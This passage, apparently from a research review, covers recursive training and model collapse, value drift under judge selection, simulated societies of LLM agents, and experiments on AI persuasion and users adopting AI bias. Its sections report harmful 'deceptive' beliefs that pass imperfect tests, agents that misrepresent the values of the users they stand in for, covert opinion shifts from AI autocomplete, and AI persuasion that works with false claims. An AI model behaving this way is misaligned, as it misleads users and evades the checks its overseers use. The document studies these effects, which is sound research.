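These experiments measure words and facts, but what happens to rare material matters for values too, because a value that few people hold leaves few traces in text. Le, whose model of people who ask an AI instead of finding out for themselves is described with Rogers' paradox, also trained lineages, sequences of models in which each learns partly from the previous one's output. The simplest model chose each word mainly based on the two before it. Its first training text was 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*.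 Le ran each condition five times for 12 generations and counted how many of the book's rarer words, those outside the 1,000 most frequent, were still in the training text.

In the purely synthetic lineage, which received no fresh human text, 20% of the Darwin words in the first corpus remained. With 30% fresh text, 75% remained. The purely synthetic lineage's perplexity on human text rose 7.7-fold, and one of its last sentences was "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

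Chance alone explains the loss of rare words. If a word occurs once in a corpus, and the next corpus is a random sample of the same size, the word has a 37% chance of being absent. Its chance of surviving 12 such copies is 14%, compared with 52% for a word that started with five occurrences and 95% for one that started with twenty. Le calculated this sampling loss with fresh text added and without fitting anything to the results, and the calculation matched the share of rare words at every generation to within three percentage points. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) likewise found that the time until a word is forgotten grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. Hardt's convergence results leave out this sampling error.

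Le writes the whole process as one chain:

q(t+1) = φ + (1 − φ)·σ·(1 − u)·q(t)

Let q be the share of knowledge units (words or facts) that the lineage still has, φ the chance that the fresh text supplies a unit, σ the chance that copying preserves it, and u the chance that it has become outdated. Then q settles at φ/[1 − (1 − φ)·σ·(1 − u)]. In the Darwin runs with 30% fresh text, the fresh text alone contained 40% of the rare words, so φ is 0.4. Words don't become false, so u is 0, and the observed q of 75% requires σ to be about 0.78.

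The table applies this σ to the other runs:

| Fresh human text | Rare words in the fresh part alone | Rare words after 12 generations | Chain with σ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 49% | 44% |
| 30% | 40% | 75% | 75% (fitted) |
| 50% | 60% | 86% | 87% |

Without fresh text, a single σ fails badly because the words that survive the first few copies tend to be the ones that occur often, which are hard to lose. Le therefore uses the sampling calculation for words and the chain for facts.

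Neural networks varied in how many rare words they kept. A tiny transformer that Le trained from scratch on individual characters kept only 4% after six generations, partly because it misspelled many of them. OPT-125m kept 59% after ten generations without fresh text and 81% with 30% fresh text. Sampling loss alone would have left it with 33% in the run without fresh text. It probably kept more because each generation started again from the same pretrained weights, which hold vocabulary that doesn't have to be copied from one generation to the next. Large companies that build each model on the last one's weights would have less of this protection.

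### Facts that change

To test copying in a changing world, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and had OPT-125m learn where they lived from short sentences. Between generations, each person moved with probability u. Some lineages restarted from the original pretrained weights every time, and others inherited the previous generation's weights. Le then asked the models where people lived. These are the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations six to ten, with answers that had once been true in brackets:

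| Chance of moving (u) | Restarted weights: correct (outdated) | Inherited weights: correct (outdated) | Only fresh text: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 0.1 | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 0.4 | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

Inheriting weights helps most when facts stay the same, because each generation adds to what the last one stored. In a changing world, the weights also accumulate outdated information, such as old addresses. This resembles the lag in the DeepMind model, where an assistant's memory of a user slows adaptation, but here the errors concern facts.

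Le estimated φ and σ from the lineages where nobody moved, then predicted the other lineages by changing only u. For restarted lineages, predicted accuracy was off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for people mentioned a few times in the text and 0.9 points for those mentioned about once. The method failed for the 200 most-mentioned people, with errors of up to 70 points, because their facts hardly faded in the static world, which made φ and σ impossible to tell apart. It also fit lineages with inherited weights poorly.

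### When a judge selects the training data

Developers usually filter synthetic text before they train on it. Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model itself rated most probable, and this sped up the loss of rare words. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half.

People also filter model outputs, for example when they pick one of four generated pictures to enlarge and the chosen pictures end up in a dataset. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed repeated training on such choices in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. If people choose among very many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of an output by e^r, where r is its rating, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often and people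 rate the first kind 0.5 higher. The odds of the first kind grow by a factor of 1.65 per round, so its share rises to 62%, 73% and 82% in the first three rounds and to 99% after ten. Ferbach and colleagues show that t such rounds have the same effect as one round of standard training on human ratings in which the penalty for departing from the original model has weight 1/t.

They also prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's rating, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r across outputs. The average therefore keeps rising until only the highest-rated outputs remain, which perfectly satisfies a fixed preference. Mixing in real data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best fit to that data while still raising ratings.

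Later work found limits to the benefit of human selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data does not protect the model when some of the people selecting outputs are malicious. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studied two models that train on each other's output. More human selection always brings a single model closer to people's preferences, but with two models, the influence that returns through the other model can weaken or reverse this effect.

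### Installing a value and following it

In July 2026 a researcher reported a five-week project that tracked how a value changed as a language model repeatedly trained on a selection of its own answers. The researcher first fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers per question, a judge (usually another language model) kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. Separate questions then measured the value on a scale from 0 to 1. For gambling, the score was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was how insecure the model's descriptions of its own coding habits were.

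The value moved to roughly the average of the answers the judge had kept. Over 340 rounds, predictions based on this rule were off by 0.081 on average, a modest improvement over the 0.128 error from predicting no change. The pattern agrees with *Value Drifts* (2025), which traced Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through ordinary training and found that fine-tuning on example answers quickly brings a model's stances into line with the examples.

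The more useful result is a forecast made before the judge has chosen anything:

expected shift = spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. If the answers average 0.5 with a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average 0.7. The formula needs no further factor because the best two of six draws from a bell curve average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to 1. A judge who kept only the best of twenty would shift the value about twice as far. When all six answers express the value equally, the spread is zero and selection cannot shift the value, which is another form of Ferbach and colleagues' stopping point.

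Using spread and agreement measured only in the first round, the forecast missed the final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The error grew from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Adding answers from the original model to a pool that had become uniform restored the spread and let a stuck value move again. Replacing the judge with one that always preferred the safe option reversed a run that had nearly reached the top of the scale. The researcher tried each of these two interventions only once.

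Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement. A judge's preferences depend on the answers it is given, and training changes those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this was enough to make some values rise and others fall, and a forecast from the first round could not predict which. The project also covered only two small models and short runs. It is unknown whether fairness or honesty would follow the same rule.

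### A simulation of selection by imperfect tests

A judge may reward something that only resembles the intended value. Eicher (2026) studied this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using a simulation that trains no language model. Each simulated model has a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value, which can differ. Models that score well on the test leave more descendants. Eicher calls harmful beliefs that score well "deceptive".

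When test score and true value were unrelated, a quarter of beliefs were deceptive at the start, and selection raised that share to 35%. When the two were perfectly correlated, the deceptive share fell to zero. Raising the correlation during the run lowered the deceptive share by 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Only combining both measures with random mutation reduced the deceptive share, by 9 points, and raised true value while keeping test scores about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear from the simulation whether all three were necessary.

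These numbers depend on the assumed distribution of beliefs. In a version with three clusters of beliefs, the deceptive cluster made up 10% of the initial pool, and the final deceptive share was 32%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the final one counts every harmful belief that tests well, including some from the neutral cluster.

### The people in these experiments

None of these runs includes people whose views change. Le's fresh text came from books, Wikipedia and research abstracts, and Ferbach and colleagues assume fixed ratings. Wei and colleagues came closest, retraining an image generator for 20 rounds on pictures chosen by a simulated user whose taste moved towards the model's output. When the user initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%, and when the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. When 90%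 of each training set was real pictures, all ten categories stayed close to equally common.

The change in the user's taste contributed little to this outcome. The taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round, or at most 18% over the whole run, so one category would have taken over in almost the same way if the taste had stayed fixed. Wei and colleagues found that faster adaptation mainly changed how quickly the taste moved, not whether one category took over.

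They also showed that the choice of real data can matter more than its quantity. Real pictures spread evenly over all categories failed to keep four threatened categories above 8% of the output, even when real pictures made up half the training set. A mixture aimed at those categories kept them above 8% with real pictures making up only a third of the training set.

Human text counts as fresh only if it does not echo a model, as with Hardt's stable signal. If 40% of the human text in Le's word lineages with 30% fresh text echoed a model, the fresh share would fall to 18%, and the lineages would keep between 49% and 75% of their rare words.

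## Simulated societies made of language-model agents

Some researchers use language models to simulate people whose views change. Each language-model agent receives a written description of a person, exchanges messages with other agents, and revises its opinion by writing text. Researchers don't have to choose an influence weight or a listening threshold in advance, because the way the language model responds to arguments replaces the update rule. This response differs between models, and researchers can only find out what it is by running the simulation and measuring.

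### How a simulation works

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early example with ten agents, all played by GPT-3.5. Each agent has a persona, a short text with a name, age, occupation, political leaning, initial opinion and other details. The persona is the first entry in the agent's memory, which is text the program includes in the prompt whenever the agent acts. One version of the memory adds every tweet the agent writes or reads, and another keeps rewriting a short summary.

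At each of 100 steps, the program picks two agents at random. One writes a tweet about a claim, and the other reads it and writes a reaction. A second language model rates the reaction on a five-level scale from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive), and this rating becomes the reader's new opinion. After the last step, Chuang and colleagues calculated the average and standard deviation (spread) of the agents' opinions. The agents started evenly distributed over the five levels, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

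The prompt also told agents to use no information from outside the simulation. Without that instruction, agents invented outside information, such as conversations with imaginary friends, at a rate of about 15%.

The 15 topics all had a known answer, so this simulation concerns factual beliefs, not values. Agents discussed a true and a false version of each claim, for instance that global warming is real or that it is a conspiracy. They tended towards the accepted answer whatever their personas. With the full memory, the average opinion ended at −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones, and the standard deviation fell to about 0.6 for both.

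The two averages are consistent with a pull of about 0.9 points towards the truth and a further pull of 0.4 points towards disagreeing with whatever claim the agents were discussing. If accuracy were the only influence, the averages would be equal in size and opposite in sign.

Opinions stayed divided when the prompt told agents to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". The final standard deviation of opinions was 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones, close to the initial spread. Chuang and colleagues note that classical models also predict division when people have confirmation bias. But the instruction is almost a bounded confidence rule written in English, so the result mainly confirms that GPT-3.5 followed it.

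### One hundred agents and one authority

In Chuang and colleagues' simulation, agents influenced only one another. Qiu and colleagues added an AI that learns from the population it advises. GPT-4.1 nano simulated all 100 agents and the AI authority they consulted. The agents' initial opinions came from Reddit posts on four contested topics, including whether population decline is good for future young people and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

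In every round, the authority read all 100 opinions and wrote one statement combining them. Each agent read this statement as an expert's view and rewrote its own opinion. Another model, GPT-4.1, then scored each opinion from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions that a third, Grok 3, had drawn from the Reddit posts. The prompt described trust in words such as "high trust", so there is no number to compare with the trust threshold in Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian model.

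Opinions on the question about Ginsburg started in two peaks with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they formed a single narrow peak near 0.9. Opinions on all four topics ended near 0.9 or 0.1. Qiu and colleagues report that the pattern held across eight runs and with different starting distributions. Some agents switched sides, and others moved to hedged statements.

Averaging models predict this narrowing when everybody reads the same summary. The move to 0.9 is harder to explain, because averaging would have left the population at 0.5. The authority may have exaggerated whichever view was more popular, since language models tend to favour popular beliefs, as Qiu and colleagues note. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 nano may itself be biased on these topics.

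The simulation also doesn't show lock-in in the strict sense, because the agents never encountered new evidence that they could have ignored. Qiu and colleagues list adding such evidence as a next step. Instead of being retrained, the authority read the latest opinions in its prompt, which corresponds to a retraining rate near 1.

### The model's own opinion

When one language model plays every agent, all the agents share its leanings. Suppose that agents influence one another equally, and that each also moves a share b of the way towards the model's position B in every round. Their influence on one another leaves the average X unchanged, so X behaves like a single person who listens to a fixed source and ends at B, however small b is. With X at 0.5, B at 0.9 and b = 0.02, the average is 0.70 after 34 rounds and 0.89 after 200. A pull of 2% per round would be enough to produce the shift on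 Ginsburg. The pull works like the "invisible neighbor" in the equations for AI editing, but nobody added it on purpose. Researchers could test for it by running the same topic twice, starting with a majority on a different side each time. If both runs ended at the same extreme, the model's leaning would be the likelier explanation.

Researchers have found such pulls by fitting classical opinion models to agents' conversations. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), a bias term improved predictions more than any other mechanism considered. Among the language models tested, Llama 3.1 followed its own bias almost entirely, while Qwen3 responded most to its neighbours.

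Friedkin and Johnsen's rule updates opinions by averaging, so no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that agents from some model families do leave that range, because they are drawn to an anchor that differs from their initial opinion. For other families, the anchor is the same as the initial opinion, and the rule holds. This may explain why an earlier study by He and colleagues found agents "largely consistent" with the rule.

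A model's leaning on a topic is also easy to confuse with a habit of agreeing. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses both a normal and a negated wording of each statement, since an agent that agrees with both is showing this habit rather than an opinion. The researchers also keep each measurement question out of the agent's later context so that it does not affect the conversation.

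### Accepting arguments in one direction

Agents that accept whatever they hear would also converge, but their average opinion would have no preferred direction. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau, Pansanella and Rossetti (2025) studied agents debating the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every part. The question has no accepted answer that could attract the agents, yet they were more likely to accept an opinion the more it agreed with the statement under discussion. They neither ignored distant opinions, as bounded confidence would predict, nor agreed indiscriminately. The agents also often produced fallacious arguments, and these changed opinions too.

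Suppose an agent that hears a more agreeing opinion moves one step up the scale 60% of the time, while one that hears a less agreeing opinion moves one step down 30% of the time. If both kinds of encounter are equally common, an agent moves up by an average of 0.15 steps per encounter. If both probabilities were 60%, as with plain sycophancy, the upward and downward moves would cancel. The asymmetry therefore makes opinions drift upward as long as agents with different opinions keep meeting.

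The direction varies between simulations. The agents in Chuang and colleagues' simulation leaned slightly towards disagreement. That simulation used a different model and different prompts, and it concerned factual claims.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, put 100 agents into networks and varied homophily, the tendency to have ties with like-minded others, from 0 to 1. Opinions ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) that the ship is the same. In each round, every agent debated with a random neighbour. The language model generated the agent's response, and a fixed rule then moved the agent's opinion one step closer to the neighbour's if the agent accepted the argument, or one step away if it rejected it.

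When half the agents started at each extreme and homophily was low, agents played by Llama 3.2 3B moved to the agreeing side within about 20 rounds. Agents played by Gemma 3 4B stayed split in half for all 100 rounds, at every level of homophily. They began to move only when the prompt included the distribution of their neighbours' opinions.

When only ten of the 100 Llama agents agreed at the start, agreement still prevailed if homophily was 0, because the other 90 had ties only to those ten and so heard only agreement. With more mixed ties, opinions stayed mostly on the disagreeing side. Telling the agents their neighbours' opinions, however, made agreement the most common opinion even at a homophily of 0.75. Most neighbours of the majority had started out strongly disagreeing in that network, so social pressure alone would have worked against agreement.

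The wording of the prompts may also have affected these results. The published prompt lets agents accept the argument, reject it, or "'IGNORE' your original opinion". An agent that took the third option literally would give up its opinion, but the program records that response as no change. Cau and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one topic, one network per level of homophily and one debate format, and that they did not try a version in which rejecting an argument leaves an agent's opinion unchanged.

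### Few agents drift, yet the population is distorted

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), the largest of these studies on values, based its agents on 1,238 real participants in the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, work, politics and family. Each agent received a participant's demographic details and position on two scales developed by Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival and security to one on self-expression. The researchers divided each scale into three levels and randomly assigned each agent a more or less persuasive and receptive style of conversation.

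Pairs of agents from different cultures then discussed one of 15 topics related to their occupations, such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. After each conversation, the program added a summary to each agent's memory, including any change in the agent's stance. Agents averaged about six conversations each. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each agent had expressed. An agent counted as faithful if the values in its first two conversations matched its assigned profile, and as having drifted if the values in its whole history differed from those in the first two conversations.

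The table uses the stricter of two scoring schemes, which counts an undecided stance as a mismatch. The last two columns give the share of agents with each final profile.

| Model | Faithful at the start | Drifted | Traditional and survival-oriented (assigned: 10.3%) | Moderate on both scales (assigned: 19.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% | 7.7% |
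| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% | 6.6% |

A simulated population can be distorted even when its agents drift little, because drift is measured against an agent's own baseline conversations and distortion against the views the agents should hold. Suppose 100 agents should hold moderate views, but 60 of them express traditional ones in their first conversation and continue to do so. None of them has drifted, yet the simulated population contains 40 moderates instead of 100. Most of the distortion in the table arises this way. The drift figures may be somewhat low, because an agent's whole history includes the two baseline conversations, which make up about a third of the average total.

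Atif and colleagues point out that human values are also fairly stable over time. But the program repeats the persona in each prompt, which acts like the anchor in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. Six conversations in quick succession are also weak evidence about years of a person's life.

Agents with a persuasive style had three to five times the odds of misrepresenting their profile. Atif and colleagues suggest that the instruction to persuade conflicts with the instruction to hold certain values. When they removed the demographic details and kept only the values, faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. This test used 82 agents spread evenly over the possible profiles, so the different mix of profiles may explain part of the gain. The shift from traditional and moderate profiles to traditional and survival-oriented ones persisted in all three models.

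The percentages are approximate. On 40 conversations, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second candidate judge, GPT-5.2, scored only 0.10. If the judge tends to classify practical worries about income or water as survival values, some of the distortion comes from the measurement rather than the agents.

### Mixing personalities

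The lock-in simulation measured the spread of opinions, but a population can also be divided by who hears whom. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) measured both in 991 simulations of 100-agent societies, with six political topics and six language models. Agents posted on a platform whose feed favoured opinions close to their own, and they also gave their opinions privately when asked. The experiments varied the agents' Big Five personality traits, a standard set that includes openness and agreeableness.

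Societies whose agents had more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinion but were less segregated into camps. In uniform societies, agents mostly agreed and heard views like their own, which Bin Tareaf calls a consensual echo chamber. A narrowing spread of opinion could therefore look like reconciliation even though agents were hearing fewer opposing views.

More openness increased polarization in disagreeable societies and reduced it in agreeable ones. A second model family showed the same pattern, but Bin Tareaf describes the main model's estimate as influence-driven, which usually means that a few observations account for much of it. Every society also discussed a neutral filler topic as a control, which showed that one measure differed between model families only because the models answered rating questions in different styles.

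### Do the agents behave like people?

The most direct test compares simulated groups with human ones. *DEBATE* (2025) collected discussions among 2,788 people in 697 groups, then had seven language models play "digital twins" of the participants. Without further training, the simulated groups converged much more strongly than the human ones. Fine-tuning three smaller models on the human discussions reduced this excess convergence, even for new groups and topics, but the agents still changed their opinions differently from the people they represented. Simulations that use such agents may therefore predict a loss of diversity where human groups would stay diverse.

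Human-sounding conversations are weak evidence that a simulated society behaves like a real one. In Atif and colleagues' study, Gemini's agents showed about as much variety in how they asked, answered and disagreed as people did in a set of real dialogues, yet more than half of these agents misrepresented their values. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls for evidence that agents, mechanisms and overall outcomes all match the society being simulated. One established approach requires a simulation to reproduce several observed patterns at once, because many different rules can produce any single pattern. Convergence, for example, could come from averaging, a shared bias or one-sided acceptance, and each would lead to a different end point.

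A systematic review by Larooij and Törnberg, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that the field pays too little attention to validation. They argue that language models may make the problem worse, since nobody can read the agents' rules as they would an equation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites other reviews reporting that agents converge on an "average persona" and that results change with the prompt and the model version. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that no earlier study had compared several opinion models across different language models under one matched procedure. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the language model or from the design of the experiment.

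### AI agents as a population of their own

The same simulations can also show how AI systems affect one another when people deploy many of them. When the agents themselves are the subject, a model's leaning is a finding rather than the error it would be if they stood in for voters. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with alignment training seek consensus even without a persona. According to Cau, Failla and Rossetti, groups of agents also develop shared conventions and collective preferences by interacting.

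For this purpose, the agents should resemble the systems that companies deploy, with the same models, instructions and tools, but they need not resemble people. Results from Llama 3.2 3B may not hold for larger or later models. Atif and colleagues' results also matter if people send assistants to negotiate or debate for them, because an assistant that misstates its user's values from the first conversation causes harm even if it never drifts.

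The fitted models could also be used to estimate the rate at which assistants copy one another, which the DeepMind model assumes. The comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 suggests that this rate differs greatly between models, at least when agents influence one another through conversation rather than training data.

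## Experiments that measure how far people adopt what an AI says

Most of the models assume a value for how strongly people respond to an AI, but controlled experiments can measure it. Researchers typically ask people for their opinions, assign some of them at random to an AI that takes a particular position, and then ask again. The difference between the groups measures how far people adopted the AI's position. Researchers usually report it in points on a rating scale, so a modeller has to convert it before using it in a model.

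### From points on a scale to an influence weight

The influence weight a is the share of the gap to the AI that a person closes, so the conversion needs three numbers:

a = (x after − x before) / (y − x before)

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) includes an experiment in which 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. On their own, they overestimated by 0.62 percentage points on average. They then made 30 estimates alongside an algorithm that overestimated by 24.96 points. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it, but their estimates were now 2.66 points too high on average.

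a = (2.66 − 0.62) / (24.96 − 0.62) = 0.084

Part of this shift may not come from the algorithm's bias, since people also overestimated by 1.26 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. Using that figure as the baseline lowers a to 0.06. Both values are averages over all 30 estimates, including the first few, when people had hardly seen the algorithm's answers. If people instead closed a constant share of the gap with each estimate, a is about 0.005 when a time step is one estimate and 0.14 when it is one session.

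A modeller also needs to know how long the shift lasts. A one-off push that reaches everybody has a permanent effect under plain averaging but fades under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. The modeller also needs to know how the shift varies between people, because an average shift of a tenth of the gap could mean that everyone moved a tenth of the way or that one person in ten adopted the AI's view completely. And since people use assistants repeatedly, the modeller needs to know whether further exposure adds to the shift.

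### Repeated judgements with a biased AI

Glickman and Sharot's other main experiment followed a bias from people to an AI and back. Fifty people looked briefly at arrays of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. Human answers in this task are noisy, and a model can predict noisy answers better by choosing the more common one more often than people do.

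Another 50 people, who had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time on their own, then made 300 judgements and saw the classifier's answer after each one. Their first answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block and 61% in the last, which closed 75% of the gap. This is again about 0.5% per judgement. But the shift grew fairly steadily, whereas an averaging rule predicts large steps at first and smaller ones as the gap closes.

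One pass through the loop increased the bias from 3 points to 11. The averaging models cannot produce this increase, because their AI never becomes more extreme than the people it learns from. The result looks more like Hardt's recursion with a multiplier of almost 4, which would cause runaway drift if it persisted. The multiplier could not stay that high for long, since nobody can choose "more sad" more than 100% of the time. Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once, so they did not measure how the multiplier changes.

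People's bias did not grow when they saw another person's answers instead of the classifier's. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with a person and 33% of disagreements with the AI. Much of this difference came from how the answers were labeled. People changed their answer 32% of the time when they believed that a human's answers came from an AI, and 17% of the time when they believed that the AI's answers came from a human. Both the label and the answers themselves affected how fast bias grew.

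Participants in the dot experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so adopting an AI's judgments can make people more accurate as well as more biased.

These tasks have correct answers. In an experiment closer to social attitudes, Glickman and Sharot asked 100 people which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time. Some then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They chose white men significantly more often afterwards, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, descriptions written by GPT-3.5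 strengthened or reversed people's gender stereotypes, depending on which way the descriptions leaned.

The effect can last after people stop using the AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who classified tissue images with help from a faulty AI, in a simulated medical task, kept making the same kind of mistake as the AI when they later worked without it.

### Writing with a biased assistant

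Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some of them used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

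*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who were offered these phrases ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the opinions of people who wrote alone. If those who wrote alone averaged between 2 and 3 and the AI's position was 5, a is roughly 0.15 to 0.25 for one session.

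About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. The second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion moved. People who had the assistant moved towards its position, and the control group did not.

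In the network model of AI editing, the AI would therefore influence adopters both when they read edited posts and when they write their own, and turning down its suggestions would not fully protect them. How the influence works is still unclear. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how co-writing changes the way people engage with ideas, also notes that there is no detailed account of how AI suggestions introduce new ideas into people's writing.

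### Conversations meant to persuade

In a large 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues showed that conversations with an AI can change voters' preferences. In another large study that year, in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that an AI persuades best when its instructions tell it to provide information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this strategy in experiments that compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a persuader, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

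The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The figure was 4.7 points for randomly recruited members of the public, 6.9 for professional fundraisers, and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, which was not significantly more than before.

Here a is the 13-point shift divided by the gap between people's starting position and the AI's. If the AI's position counts as full agreement (100) and people start at 50, the gap is 50 and a is 0.26. If they start at 40 or 60, a is 0.22 or 0.32. For an ordinary stranger, a would be about 0.09 from a starting point of 50. The AI moved people almost three times as far as a stranger did, which is close to the ratio in Glickman and Sharot's experiment (33% against 11%). This ratio is required in models that include both an AI and social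 ties, though friends may well have more influence than strangers.

The AI's advantage depended on how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. So a depends partly on the interface, and a model fitted to long written replies may not describe short ones.

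True and false claims persuaded people about equally well. How much participants thought their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims. The remedies for Rogers' paradox all rely on people noticing when an answer is wrong, and in these conversations they mostly did not.

Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who initially agreed less with the proposal (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) than among those who agreed more (3.7 points at the 75th). Under an averaging rule, people further away move further, whereas a bounded confidence rule would leave firm opponents where they were. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who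 already agree also have less room to move.

The influence extended to behaviour in a separate experiment with 2,888 people, who could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

### What remains after months

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their policy experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

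If the AI's effect faded at a constant rate, it lost about 17% per month and halved about every three and a half months. In Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, that would be a stubbornness s of 0.17 for a time step of one month, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.29. With only two measurements, the effect could just as well have dropped quickly and then stayed level for a long time.

This design can't separate anchored rules from plain averaging, although the fading seems to favour anchored rules. Participants were scattered across the population, so most of their friends and colleagues had not talked to the persuaders and still held the old view. Plain averaging also predicts that participants would drift back toward that view. Learning from their own experience would have the same effect if the AI had moved them away from what that experience suggests. An experiment that exposed entire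 communities to the persuaders could test whether the shift lasts when everyone has moved together.

Earlier studies followed participants for shorter periods. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed participants for two months. The 2025 study in *Science* followed its participants for one month. Conspiracy theories are factual claims, so an AI that refutes one gives people evidence they can use again when the topic comes up. People may have less evidence to help them keep a new policy opinion.

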